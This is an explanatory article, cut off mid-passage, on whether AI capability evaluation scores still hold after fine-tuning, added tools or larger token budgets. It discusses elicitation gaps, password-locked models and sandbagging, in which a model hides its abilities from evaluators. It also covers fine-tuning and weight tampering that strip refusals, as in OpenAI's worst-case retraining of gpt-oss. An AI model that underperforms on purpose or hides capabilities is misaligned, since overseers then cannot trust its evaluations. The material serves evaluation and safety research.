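# Do capability evaluation results still hold after fine-tuning, new tools or a longer context?

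## What an evaluation result is a result about

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as exam questions, software bugs to fix or simulated computers to break into, and count how many it completes. AI companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and customers use them to choose between models. But models usually change after the test. Developers train them further, connect them to search engines and to programs that run code, and give them longer documents and longer jobs. After these changes, the old result may no longer hold.

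An evaluation score describes the system that the evaluators tested. If a model solved 20% of a set of tasks in March and its developer changed it in June, the score is still true of the March system. Whether it also supports a conclusion about the June system depends on what changed and on what the conclusion is.

An evaluation tests a configuration, meaning the language model and everything else that produced the score. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent, which is a model that acts through tools over many steps, means evaluating the model and the software around it working together.

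### The parts of a configuration

The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model acquires in training. They determine how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so the model learns nothing lasting from a conversation. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on the model's own scored attempts (reinforcement learning). It changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, which is why it can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Lin calls it a misconception that fine-tuning adds a detachable filter to an untouched core.

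The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions and tools, manages its context and controls when the model stops. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format. The harness then runs the search or the code and adds the result to the model's next input. None of this requires changing the weights.

The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. The token budget is the total it may read and write on one task, which can be far larger. A model with a window of 200,000 tokens can process two million tokens on a long task if the harness uses compaction, which means replacing the earlier part of the run with a summary when the window is nearly full. The model then continues without whatever the summary left out.

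Too small a token budget can make a model look incapable. In a small experiment in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), eleven models received the same prompt twice. Eight ran out of tokens and returned invalid answers when output was capped at 1,500 tokens, but all eleven returned valid answers when the cap was 8,000. The lower cap was deliberately artificial, but real caps often go unreported. A survey in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found no stated token budget in 42 of 61 published test setups.

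A score can therefore be written as

S(weights, harness, budget; tasks)

or S(w, h, b; T) for short: the score that these weights, in this harness and with this budget, obtain on these tasks. Tools and compaction belong to the harness term. The scoring rule goes with the tasks, since a task is incomplete without a criterion of success. That rule is not a formality. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), five harnesses around the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, differ by about three points in average score and by about nine in the share of tasks that earned full marks.

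Each of the changes in question now has a place:

- Fine-tuning replaces the weights, giving S(w′, h, b; T).
- Web search or a code tool replaces the harness, giving S(w, h′, b; T).
- A longer context raises the budget, giving S(w, h, b′; T). If the run is long enough to need compaction, the harness term changes too.

If "longer context" means that the model must read longer documents to answer, the tasks have changed as well, and the old and new scores come from different tests. Product releases often change several terms at once, and then nobody can tell from the two scores alone which change caused the difference.

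Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give a more detailed relative of this notation. They write the observed result on question *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's true ability on the question and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are systematic shifts. The shift s comes from the phrasing of the question, r from settings such as how randomly the model chooses tokens, and g from surroundings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. (Their *h* stands for those settings, not for the harness.) Adding questions averages out the random error but not g, because every question runs under the same system prompt. Jo and Wilson conclude that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement of it.

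### Three inferences from one score

An invented model called Alder solves 40 of 200 hacking tasks (20%) when its developer runs it without tools. The developer decided beforehand that a model scoring 40% or more would be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, so it declares Alder to be below that threshold. A second invented model, Birch, solves 25% of the same tasks.

People could draw at least three conclusions from this test. One is that Alder can solve at least 20% of tasks like these, which is a lower-bound claim. The developer's conclusion that Alder cannot reach 40% is an upper-bound claim. The conclusion that Birch is better at hacking than Alder is a ranking. All three rest on the same scores, yet they break under different changes:

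| Invented case | Alder | Birch | "Alder can solve at least 20%" | "Alder cannot reach 40%" | "Birch beats Alder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, no tools | 20% | 25% | holds | holds | holds |
| Both models get an optional code tool | 45% | 30% | holds | fails | fails |
| Alder is fine-tuned on customer-service replies | 12% | 25% | fails | holds | holds |
| Alder is fine-tuned on solved hacking tasks | 50% | 25% | holds | fails | fails |

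The lower-bound claim still holds after the code tool is added, because anyone can switch the tool off and restore the configuration that scored 20%. A poorly designed tool could lower the score of the system as shipped, but that drop would be due to the new harness. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the old configuration can be restored only if someone has kept the original ones. Training the system on polite replies to customers, for example, may have reduced its skill at hacking.

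Whether the ranking holds depends on the difference between the two models' gains. If the code tool had added 25 points to both, Alder would stand at 45% and Birch at 50%, so the developer's upper-bound claim would be false but Birch would still lead. Birch loses its lead only if Alder gains over five points more than Birch does. Unequal effects of about that size do occur. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on 642 programming tasks in three harnesses, and one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. Inkling was the exception, though, and over all the runs the choice of harness accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in whether a task was solved. A ranking with a wide gap is less likely to reverse than one with a gap of two or three points.

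Evaluators often attach a confidence interval to a score. If they repeated the test many times on fresh tasks of the same kind and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true success rate. For Alder's 40 successes in 200 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 26%.

That is well below 40%, so it supports the developer's claim, but only for Alder without tools. The interval accounts for chance variation within one configuration, not for the effects of adding a code tool or fine-tuning the model. With no successes in 128 attempts, the upper end of the interval is about 3/128, or 2.3%, by the approximation in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), but this limit also applies only to the configuration tested.

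Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can support lower-bound claims about a model's capabilities, but not upper-bound claims. They accept that a model that has completed a task can complete it, although success on test tasks may translate poorly to other settings. They reject upper-bound claims because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best performance out of a model, a process known as elicitation. The elicitation gap is the shortfall between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a security benchmark. In a new harness from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had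 several.

This is strong evidence that an elicitation gap can be enormous, but weaker evidence that every upper-bound claim is worthless. *Safety Cases* (2024) offers a more forgiving standard, under which a developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the margin of safety is large. Its example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a small and early language model. The paper requires the margin because later advances in scaffolding are difficult to rule out. On this view, the developer of Alder is betting that nothing anyone does to the model will double its score. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose fourteenfold, so a margin of twenty points may be too small.

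### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

The dispute about upper bounds depends on how we define capability. If Alder fails at hacking without a code tool and succeeds with one, was it able to hack before it had the tool?

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two senses in which a model "can" do something. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. A model possesses a capability if it would exhibit it in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French-English dictionary is not.

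An evaluation result records only what a model did during the test. One working prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks the capability would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer if some prompt would bring it out and the developer does not know which. They deliberately built models with hidden capabilities by training them to perform well only when a password was present.

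Greenblatt and colleagues say that their definition covers capabilities that a user who can only send prompts might exploit. It leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, which anyone with the weights, or with permission to fine-tune, could also exploit. A developer might therefore be right that Alder does not possess a capability in this sense and still be wrong to publish the weights for that reason. Testing with fine-tuning would reveal more of what these people could exploit, but not all of it, since Greenblatt and colleagues also note that it does not help to estimate what tools, scaffolds or very large training runs would add.

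Philosophers similarly distinguish competence from performance. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. They identify a language model with its architecture and weights, and treat everything else, including the harness, as background conditions like the lighting. Lin prefers to analyze the deployed configuration as a whole. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and its background conditions as largely a matter of convention, and would count a sufficiently complex scaffold as making a new model. In practice, a claim about "the model" should specify which terms of S are held fixed.

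A high score supports a lower-bound claim about a skill only if the model used that skill to get the score. If the vase expert has seen all these vases before and memorised their labels, he will score perfectly, but his score will be no evidence that he can spot a forgery. Harding and Sharadin give a cruder example, in which a language model is told to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for 23 + 34. It can answer correctly without adding.

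### Refusals

A model can also score zero because it refuses the task or a filter blocks the prompt. Treating that score as a lack of capability confuses capability with willingness. This problem became obvious in June 2026, when outside evaluators tried to test Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Separate AI classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model and blocked many questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic later said it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch as a precaution against misuse.

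The testing company Vals AI had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable 5 refused, as described in its *Claude Fable 5*. The pair scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When refusals were counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The higher score includes another model's answers and the lower one treats every refusal as a wrong answer, so neither measures what Fable 5 knows about science. The lower score may still be the more useful one for a biologist deciding whether to pay for the product.

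How often a model refuses tasks also depends on the configuration. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that the successor model, Fable 5.1, refused 49.3% of the tasks in one benchmark when it ran in a harness called Pi and 16.8% when it ran in Claude Code. Switching harnesses could therefore change a model's score by changing how often it refuses, even if its skill stays the same.

Evaluators can distinguish refusals from failures of capability by recording them separately. Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a classifier's refusal its own stop code. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of simulated attacks on computer systems, reran the six prompts out of 648 that models had refused and did not count the refusals as failures of capability.

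This record-keeping matters most for claims that set an upper bound on what a model can do. Refusals that come from a filter disappear when someone runs the model without the filter. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals that safety training has built into the weights, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite several works in which a small amount of data was enough. A model that scored zero because it refused the task may then do well without having learned anything new about it.

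## Early estimates of how much a finished model can still gain

Whether Alder's developer has left a wide enough margin depends on how much changes to a finished model usually add to its capabilities. Two studies before 2025 tried to measure this. One pooled published results and found large gains at small cost. The other tested it directly and found that OpenAI's own fine-tuning of GPT-4 helped a great deal, while later work on the harness added little.

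### Gains measured in training compute

Developers have traditionally used most of a language model's computing power (compute) for pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed ways to improve a model after that stage and sorted them into five kinds: teaching the model to use tools, changing its prompts, building a harness around it, generating several answers and choosing one, and preparing better data for fine-tuning.

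Such a survey has a problem of units, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
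2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose that ten times the training compute would raise a model's score from 40% to 50%, and that a search tool raises it from 40% to 47%. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, adding the tool is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(7/10), or about 5. In general, if multiplying compute by *k* adds *a* points and an enhancement adds *g* points, the enhancement is equivalent to multiplying compute by *k*^(*g*/*a*). Davidson and colleagues used this formula for a verifier, a model that rates proposed solutions to mathematics problems. About 200 times more pre-training compute added 20 points, and having people check every step of the training solutions added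 8, so the checking was equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Early estimates usually relied on finding a small enhanced model that outperformed a large plain one, because there was too little data to fit a curve. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

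One example of each kind, with the estimates of Davidson and colleagues:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of test | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | showing the model examples of step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
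| Harness | LATS, an agent that explores many possible sequences of actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing an answer | a verifier picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

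Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, though the scientific-text model was a clear exception. Far more people can therefore afford to enhance a leading model than to train one. Davidson and colleagues concluded that testers should use the best enhancements available and that developers should add a safety buffer by taking precautions at capability levels below the ones they consider dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts.

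To work out how many points to allow for a compute-equivalent gain, Alder's developer needs to know how quickly the score on the hacking tasks rises with compute. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, a gain of 5 adds about 7, which takes Alder from 20% to about 27%, well below the 40% threshold. If it adds 30 points, the same gain adds about 21, which takes Alder just over the threshold.

### How far to trust the pooled figures

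Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they lack confidence in the individual estimates. Their sources were mostly papers introducing a new technique, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks on which it did well. The estimation method may also have biased the results upward. When Davidson and colleagues had estimates from several pairs of models for the same benchmark, they generally kept the highest. That is reasonable for exact lower bounds, since the highest is the most informative, but when scores are noisy it also favours lucky results.

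A large gain can also mean that extra compute barely raises scores on that benchmark. If ten times the compute added only 2 points in the example above, the same 7-point improvement from the search tool would be equivalent to using 10^3.5, or about 3,200, times the compute. The logarithmic formula gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and voting among answers on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues called some of these figures implausibly high.

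Their estimates for step-by-step reasoning depend heavily on the choice of models. The first, more than 9, came from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had too little training for its size, so its score understated what extra compute could achieve and made the prompting look more valuable. The second estimate used data from a different set of models and put the gain between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without the prompting, so the calculation gave no meaningful result. The newer datasets also contained less mathematics, where the technique helps most, so the change of models probably explains only part of the drop.

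The gain may also change with model size. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use their tools. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later let the gain vary with compute instead of treating it as a single multiplier. For some harnesses the gain can't be calculated, because no amount of pre-training would let a bare model browse the web or run an experiment. The pooled figures leave out these cases, where an old test result is least informative.

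### METR's direct test

In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, published an experiment to find out how large a safety margin an evaluation needs to allow for later improvements to the model. Those improvements could come from the developer before the next test, or from someone who steals the weights.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, hard science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. Success rates had stopped rising by that point, so a higher limit would probably not have improved the results much.

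The experiment first compared different weights in the same simple harness, which let the model run commands and Python code. The agent succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks with a version of GPT-4 that had only been pre-trained, using a prompt adjusted to include an example. It succeeded on 30±6% with OpenAI's June 2023 release, which had also been through post-training (all the training after pre-training). The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. METR found that this improvement was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent.

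METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the harness. It adopted OpenAI's format for tool requests, added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and adjusted the prompts. In the final version, the model generated eight possible actions at each step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings selected one. This agent reached 38±6%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

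METR tentatively concluded from these results that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once it has been competently fine-tuned to work as an agent. It called the results inconclusive and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. That caution is justified, because if the errors in the two scores were independent, the harness could have added anything from nothing to about 16 points. This range is rough because both agents worked on the same tasks, so the errors may not be independent.

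METR gave reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks of suitable difficulty for its agents and kept some task families only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent solved at least one of the tasks tried, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, so the 5% figure may be too low and the estimated improvement from post-training too large.

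Other limitations could have made the estimates too low. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which allowed training on example answers but not reinforcement learning, and METR did not try many obvious techniques. The tasks also had little to do with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may have done less work on those, which would leave more room for easy gains. This last limitation is serious for a claim about hacking, such as the one about Alder, because cybersecurity tasks made up only about 2% of the total weight.

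### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies report large gains for models with little training beyond pre-training, including GPT-4 in that state and many of the survey's baselines. They differ on how much a model can still gain after post-training. METR's combination of better tools, better prompts and a way of choosing among actions added 8 points, whereas Davidson and colleagues credit single techniques of the same kinds with gains equivalent to those from five or more times the training compute.

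Both results can be converted to equivalent increases in training compute. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 scored about 25 points higher on METR's tasks. If compute accounts for the whole difference, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(8/25), or about 2, and a gain of 16 points to multiplying it by about 4. Both are below 5, so the results still disagree, though by less than the original figures suggest. The conversion is rough because OpenAI has not published the compute figures and the models differ in other ways.

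Different starting points explain part of the difference between these estimates. METR's basic agent could already run code, so the experiment measured the value of better tools, while Toolformer started from a model with no tools. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each additional enhancement on the same task brings a smaller gain than the one before. METR also averaged over 12 families of tasks, which can hide a large improvement in one narrow skill.

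But a fine-tuned model can still gain a lot from a harness. In the survey, GPT-3.5 had already been through post-training, yet in the LATS harness it outperformed GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming benchmark. METR did not test LATS, because LATS relies on the agent being able to submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow. METR's result may therefore not apply to attackers who can see that an attempt has failed and try again, as many hackers can.

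### Forecasts and later results

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how far elicitation would raise future scores. They made one forecast from 17 models in a single simple harness and another that added the best results on public leaderboards. In each forecast, they predicted a model's rating in a public contest between chatbots from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. For January 2026, they predicted scores of 54% with the simple harness and 87% with the best harnesses on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they predicted 55% and 66%.

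Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller difference on Cybench to the much smaller effort that people had put into harnesses for that benchmark, so the difference does not show that hacking scores are harder to raise. An elicitation gap estimated from public results therefore partly reflects how hard people have tried, and the estimate may be far too low for a dangerous skill that few people openly work on.

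Their data also count against METR's tentative conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a fine-tuned Anthropic model, solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. The leading harnesses often used more computation per task and prompts written for that benchmark, so some of the difference might not carry over to other work. More recent harness comparisons remain mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for those two harnesses over METR's defaults, while *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that changing the harness shifted a single model's score by up to 28 points.

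The larger change came from reinforcement learning, which METR had been unable to try. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared o1 and similar models with their likely predecessors, which had already been fine-tuned, and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. In the Claude models, where Epoch AI could separate the effect of the training from that of longer reasoning, each accounted for about half of the gain. The estimates rest on a few benchmarks and on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from. Even so, they suggest that a competently fine-tuned model may still have much to gain.

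Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about 20% as much as pre-training, far above the 1% typical in the earlier survey. Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra still cost less than 1% as much as pre-training, but that model had first learned from reasoning examples that DeepSeek-R1 generated.

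## Experiments that fine-tune a model to raise its scores

If further training can raise a finished model's score, an evaluator can do that training before the test. Alder's developer could fine-tune the model on hacking tasks as thoroughly as its budget allows and see whether it reaches 40%. Several groups have run such experiments, and their results vary widely. Fine-tuning raised one OpenAI model's score on a biology test from about zero to above the level of human experts, but barely improved its hacking.

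### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning can raise a score by bringing out an ability the model already has or by teaching it a new one. Suppose that training on ten solved hacking tasks raises a model's score on new tasks from 20% to 45%. Ten examples can hardly contain all the computer security knowledge needed for the extra successes, so the model probably had most of it already. If the same improvement took 100,000 examples, the model may well have learned the skill from them.

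The amount of training is only a clue to whether fine-tuning taught the model a new ability or brought out an existing one. A few examples could teach a small trick that many of the tasks need, and an existing ability could take a lot of training to bring out. To tell which happened, an experimenter would have to know what the model could do before the training. The only way to find out is to elicit the model's abilities, which is what the experiment is supposed to test. Greenblatt and colleagues see this problem in earlier work on undoing safety training, where it was not always clear whether fine-tuning had brought back a hidden ability or taught it again.

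Someone who has the weights can get Alder to 45% either way. The distinction matters more for a model that outsiders can only prompt, since a clever prompt is unlikely to give the model an ability it lacks.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues got around the problem by planting an ability of known size and then trying to recover it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a strong model to do a task well.
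2. Collect answers to the same kind of problem from a much weaker model.
3. Fine-tune the strong model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate the weak model when it does not.
4. Fine-tune the locked model again without using the password, and compare its new score with the score it gets when the password is present.

The programming experiment used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the strong model and Pythia-1B, about a seventh of the size, as the weak one. It used 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve. Other experiments used competition mathematics, explanations of bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

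Good demonstrations recovered the hidden ability with little training. For tasks with long answers, a single worked example was often enough to restore most of the performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, which Greenblatt and colleagues suggest is because each answer is a single choice that contains little information and is easy to memorise.

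Fine-tuning also recovered capabilities that the training examples did not cover. Training on one category of mathematics problems unlocked the others, and training on one kind of task could unlock another, even when each had its own password. This is encouraging for evaluators, who may have good demonstrations for only part of what they want to test. However, examples from a subject outside the locked set were not very effective.

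Fine-tuning recovered only some of the hidden capability, or none, when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an early and fairly weak model. The locked models overtook Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level of performance, however many examples they were trained on. An evaluator could have the same problem with a model that is better at a task than any available teacher. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

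Reinforcement learning is an alternative when there are no good demonstrations but someone can check the answers. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the experimenters fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and explaining bugs. It did much worse on mathematics because a model that imitates Pythia-1B almost never solves a competition problem, which left few correct solutions to reward.

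A short calculation shows how sharply this depends on the starting point. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a round of 640 attempts has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one correct answer. At a success rate of one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.6%, so the model will usually have nothing correct to learn from. In that case, reinforcement learning will not bring out the ability, though the model may still have it.

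### How far the planted abilities resemble real ones

Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour into their models shortly before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover. They checked this in a toy setting with very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked with a password from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning, though the number was still small. But the context that brings out a real hidden ability may be more complicated than a password, and a real model may never happen to produce the good behaviour that reinforcement learning needs.

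*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also found that training recovered performance hidden by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. But it warns that hidden performance may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training or because of reasoning about their situation. The experiment cannot provide reliable success rates, because all its sandbagging models came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and only one team tried to detect them.

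Researchers have also tried to build models that are harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a circuit-broken model as well as a password-locked one. The circuit-broken model is trained so that its internal processing, as well as its answer, differs when the password is absent. This is assumed to make the model more resistant to elicitation, which would make it a more demanding test of an evaluator's methods than a password lock that one example can remove.

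Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, extend the idea from planted locks to safeguards that developers might use. They tested models whose developers or experimenters had tried to remove dangerous knowledge or train them to refuse some requests. They attacked these models with prompts and by tampering, which means changing the weights or the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text). The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks set aside for comparison. Fine-tuning may therefore give some warning of prompts that nobody has yet found, which would make it worth doing even for a model whose weights stay private. The correlation concerns attacks on safeguards, so it is weaker evidence about skills that nobody has tried to suppress.

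Tampering can also reduce a model's general competence. If a model fails dangerous tasks after an evaluator removes its refusals, this damage may be the reason. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for standardizing such attacks, therefore measures general capability as well as compliance with harmful requests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually estimated the danger from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but the refusal rate is a poor guide to what a model will do after someone retrains it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out what gpt-oss would do after retraining by making it as dangerous as the company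 could before the release.

The team worked with a near-final version of the larger model, with about 120 billion parameters. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The training used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and had two parts. One rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% with no loss on general benchmarks such as GPQA. The other trained the model to use tools and do better in biology or cybersecurity.

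The biology training used specialist questions and exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures, and the model had a web browser. It improved most on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it refused every question, but after retraining it scored above experts, who score roughly 20%.

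The original model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the size of the jump does not measure how much the model learned. The other biology tests were harmless enough that the original model seldom refused them, so any improvement on those tests had to come from the training or the browser.

Wallace and colleagues explain the biology gains in two slightly different ways. They first credit the end of refusals and increased biological capability. Later, when explaining why the cybersecurity results were so different, they attribute most of the biology gains to the end of refusals and the browsing tool. Both explanations can be true if the increased capability was largely better use of the browser. In the notation of the first section, the training changed *w* and the browser changed *h*, so a comparison with the original model running without a browser measures both changes together.

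OpenAI built a set of exercises to train the model to find errors in laboratory procedures, but the retrained model still scored below the 54% that strong experts reach on ProtocolQA, which tests this skill. Having several copies of the model vote on the answers did not raise the score on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a terminal and a browser. Solutions to many of these challenges are online, so the team blocked the websites that contained them, and it found no cases of cheating. The team then tested the model on professional-level challenges held out of training.

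The score rose slightly, but by less than the uncertainty in the measurement. In five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must carry out a long sequence of steps, every model, including OpenAI's stronger closed model o3, scored 0% unless it received hints. Five environments is a very small sample, however. A model with a 45% chance of solving a randomly chosen environment of this kind would still fail all five about one time in twenty.

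Removing refusals and browsing, the two main sources of improvement in biology, did little to help in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused a cybersecurity task, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model did not try browsing in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. The model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking. It ran commands that took too long, made errors using its tools, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, and another few hundred exercises did not fix these problems. METR had tentatively reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4, using a much weaker training method.

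OpenAI tried other ways to raise the hacking scores, including supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger model and having the model choose among several possible actions at each step. None added more than four percentage points. More attempts would raise the scores slowly, and by extrapolation the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

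### What OpenAI concluded from it

OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge but scored lower on OpenAI's other biology benchmarks. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, whose weights were already public. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

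This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training dataset was small, and it covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their harnesses were simple, and other researchers have had better results with systems that divide the work among several agents. Reinforcement learning may also do little for abilities that depend on knowledge the model lacks. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data, and an attacker could try to restore it with further pre-training.

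The paper has some reassuring evidence on that last point. OpenAI used only about half as much of several biology datasets for gpt-oss as for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. The filtering therefore seems to have removed little useful ability, and restoring the data might not add much. This evidence is indirect, since nobody in the study continued the pre-training.

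The comparison with other open-weight models is less reliable than the one with o3. OpenAI did not give those models the same training or tools, so it may have underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. If so, gpt-oss adds less to the existing danger than the scores indicate, but the total danger is higher than they indicate. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one looks like a small step.

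### An experiment with a 40% gain

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found the opposite for hacking. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, they reported that eight hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, improved an agent's performance by more than 40% and cost less than $36.

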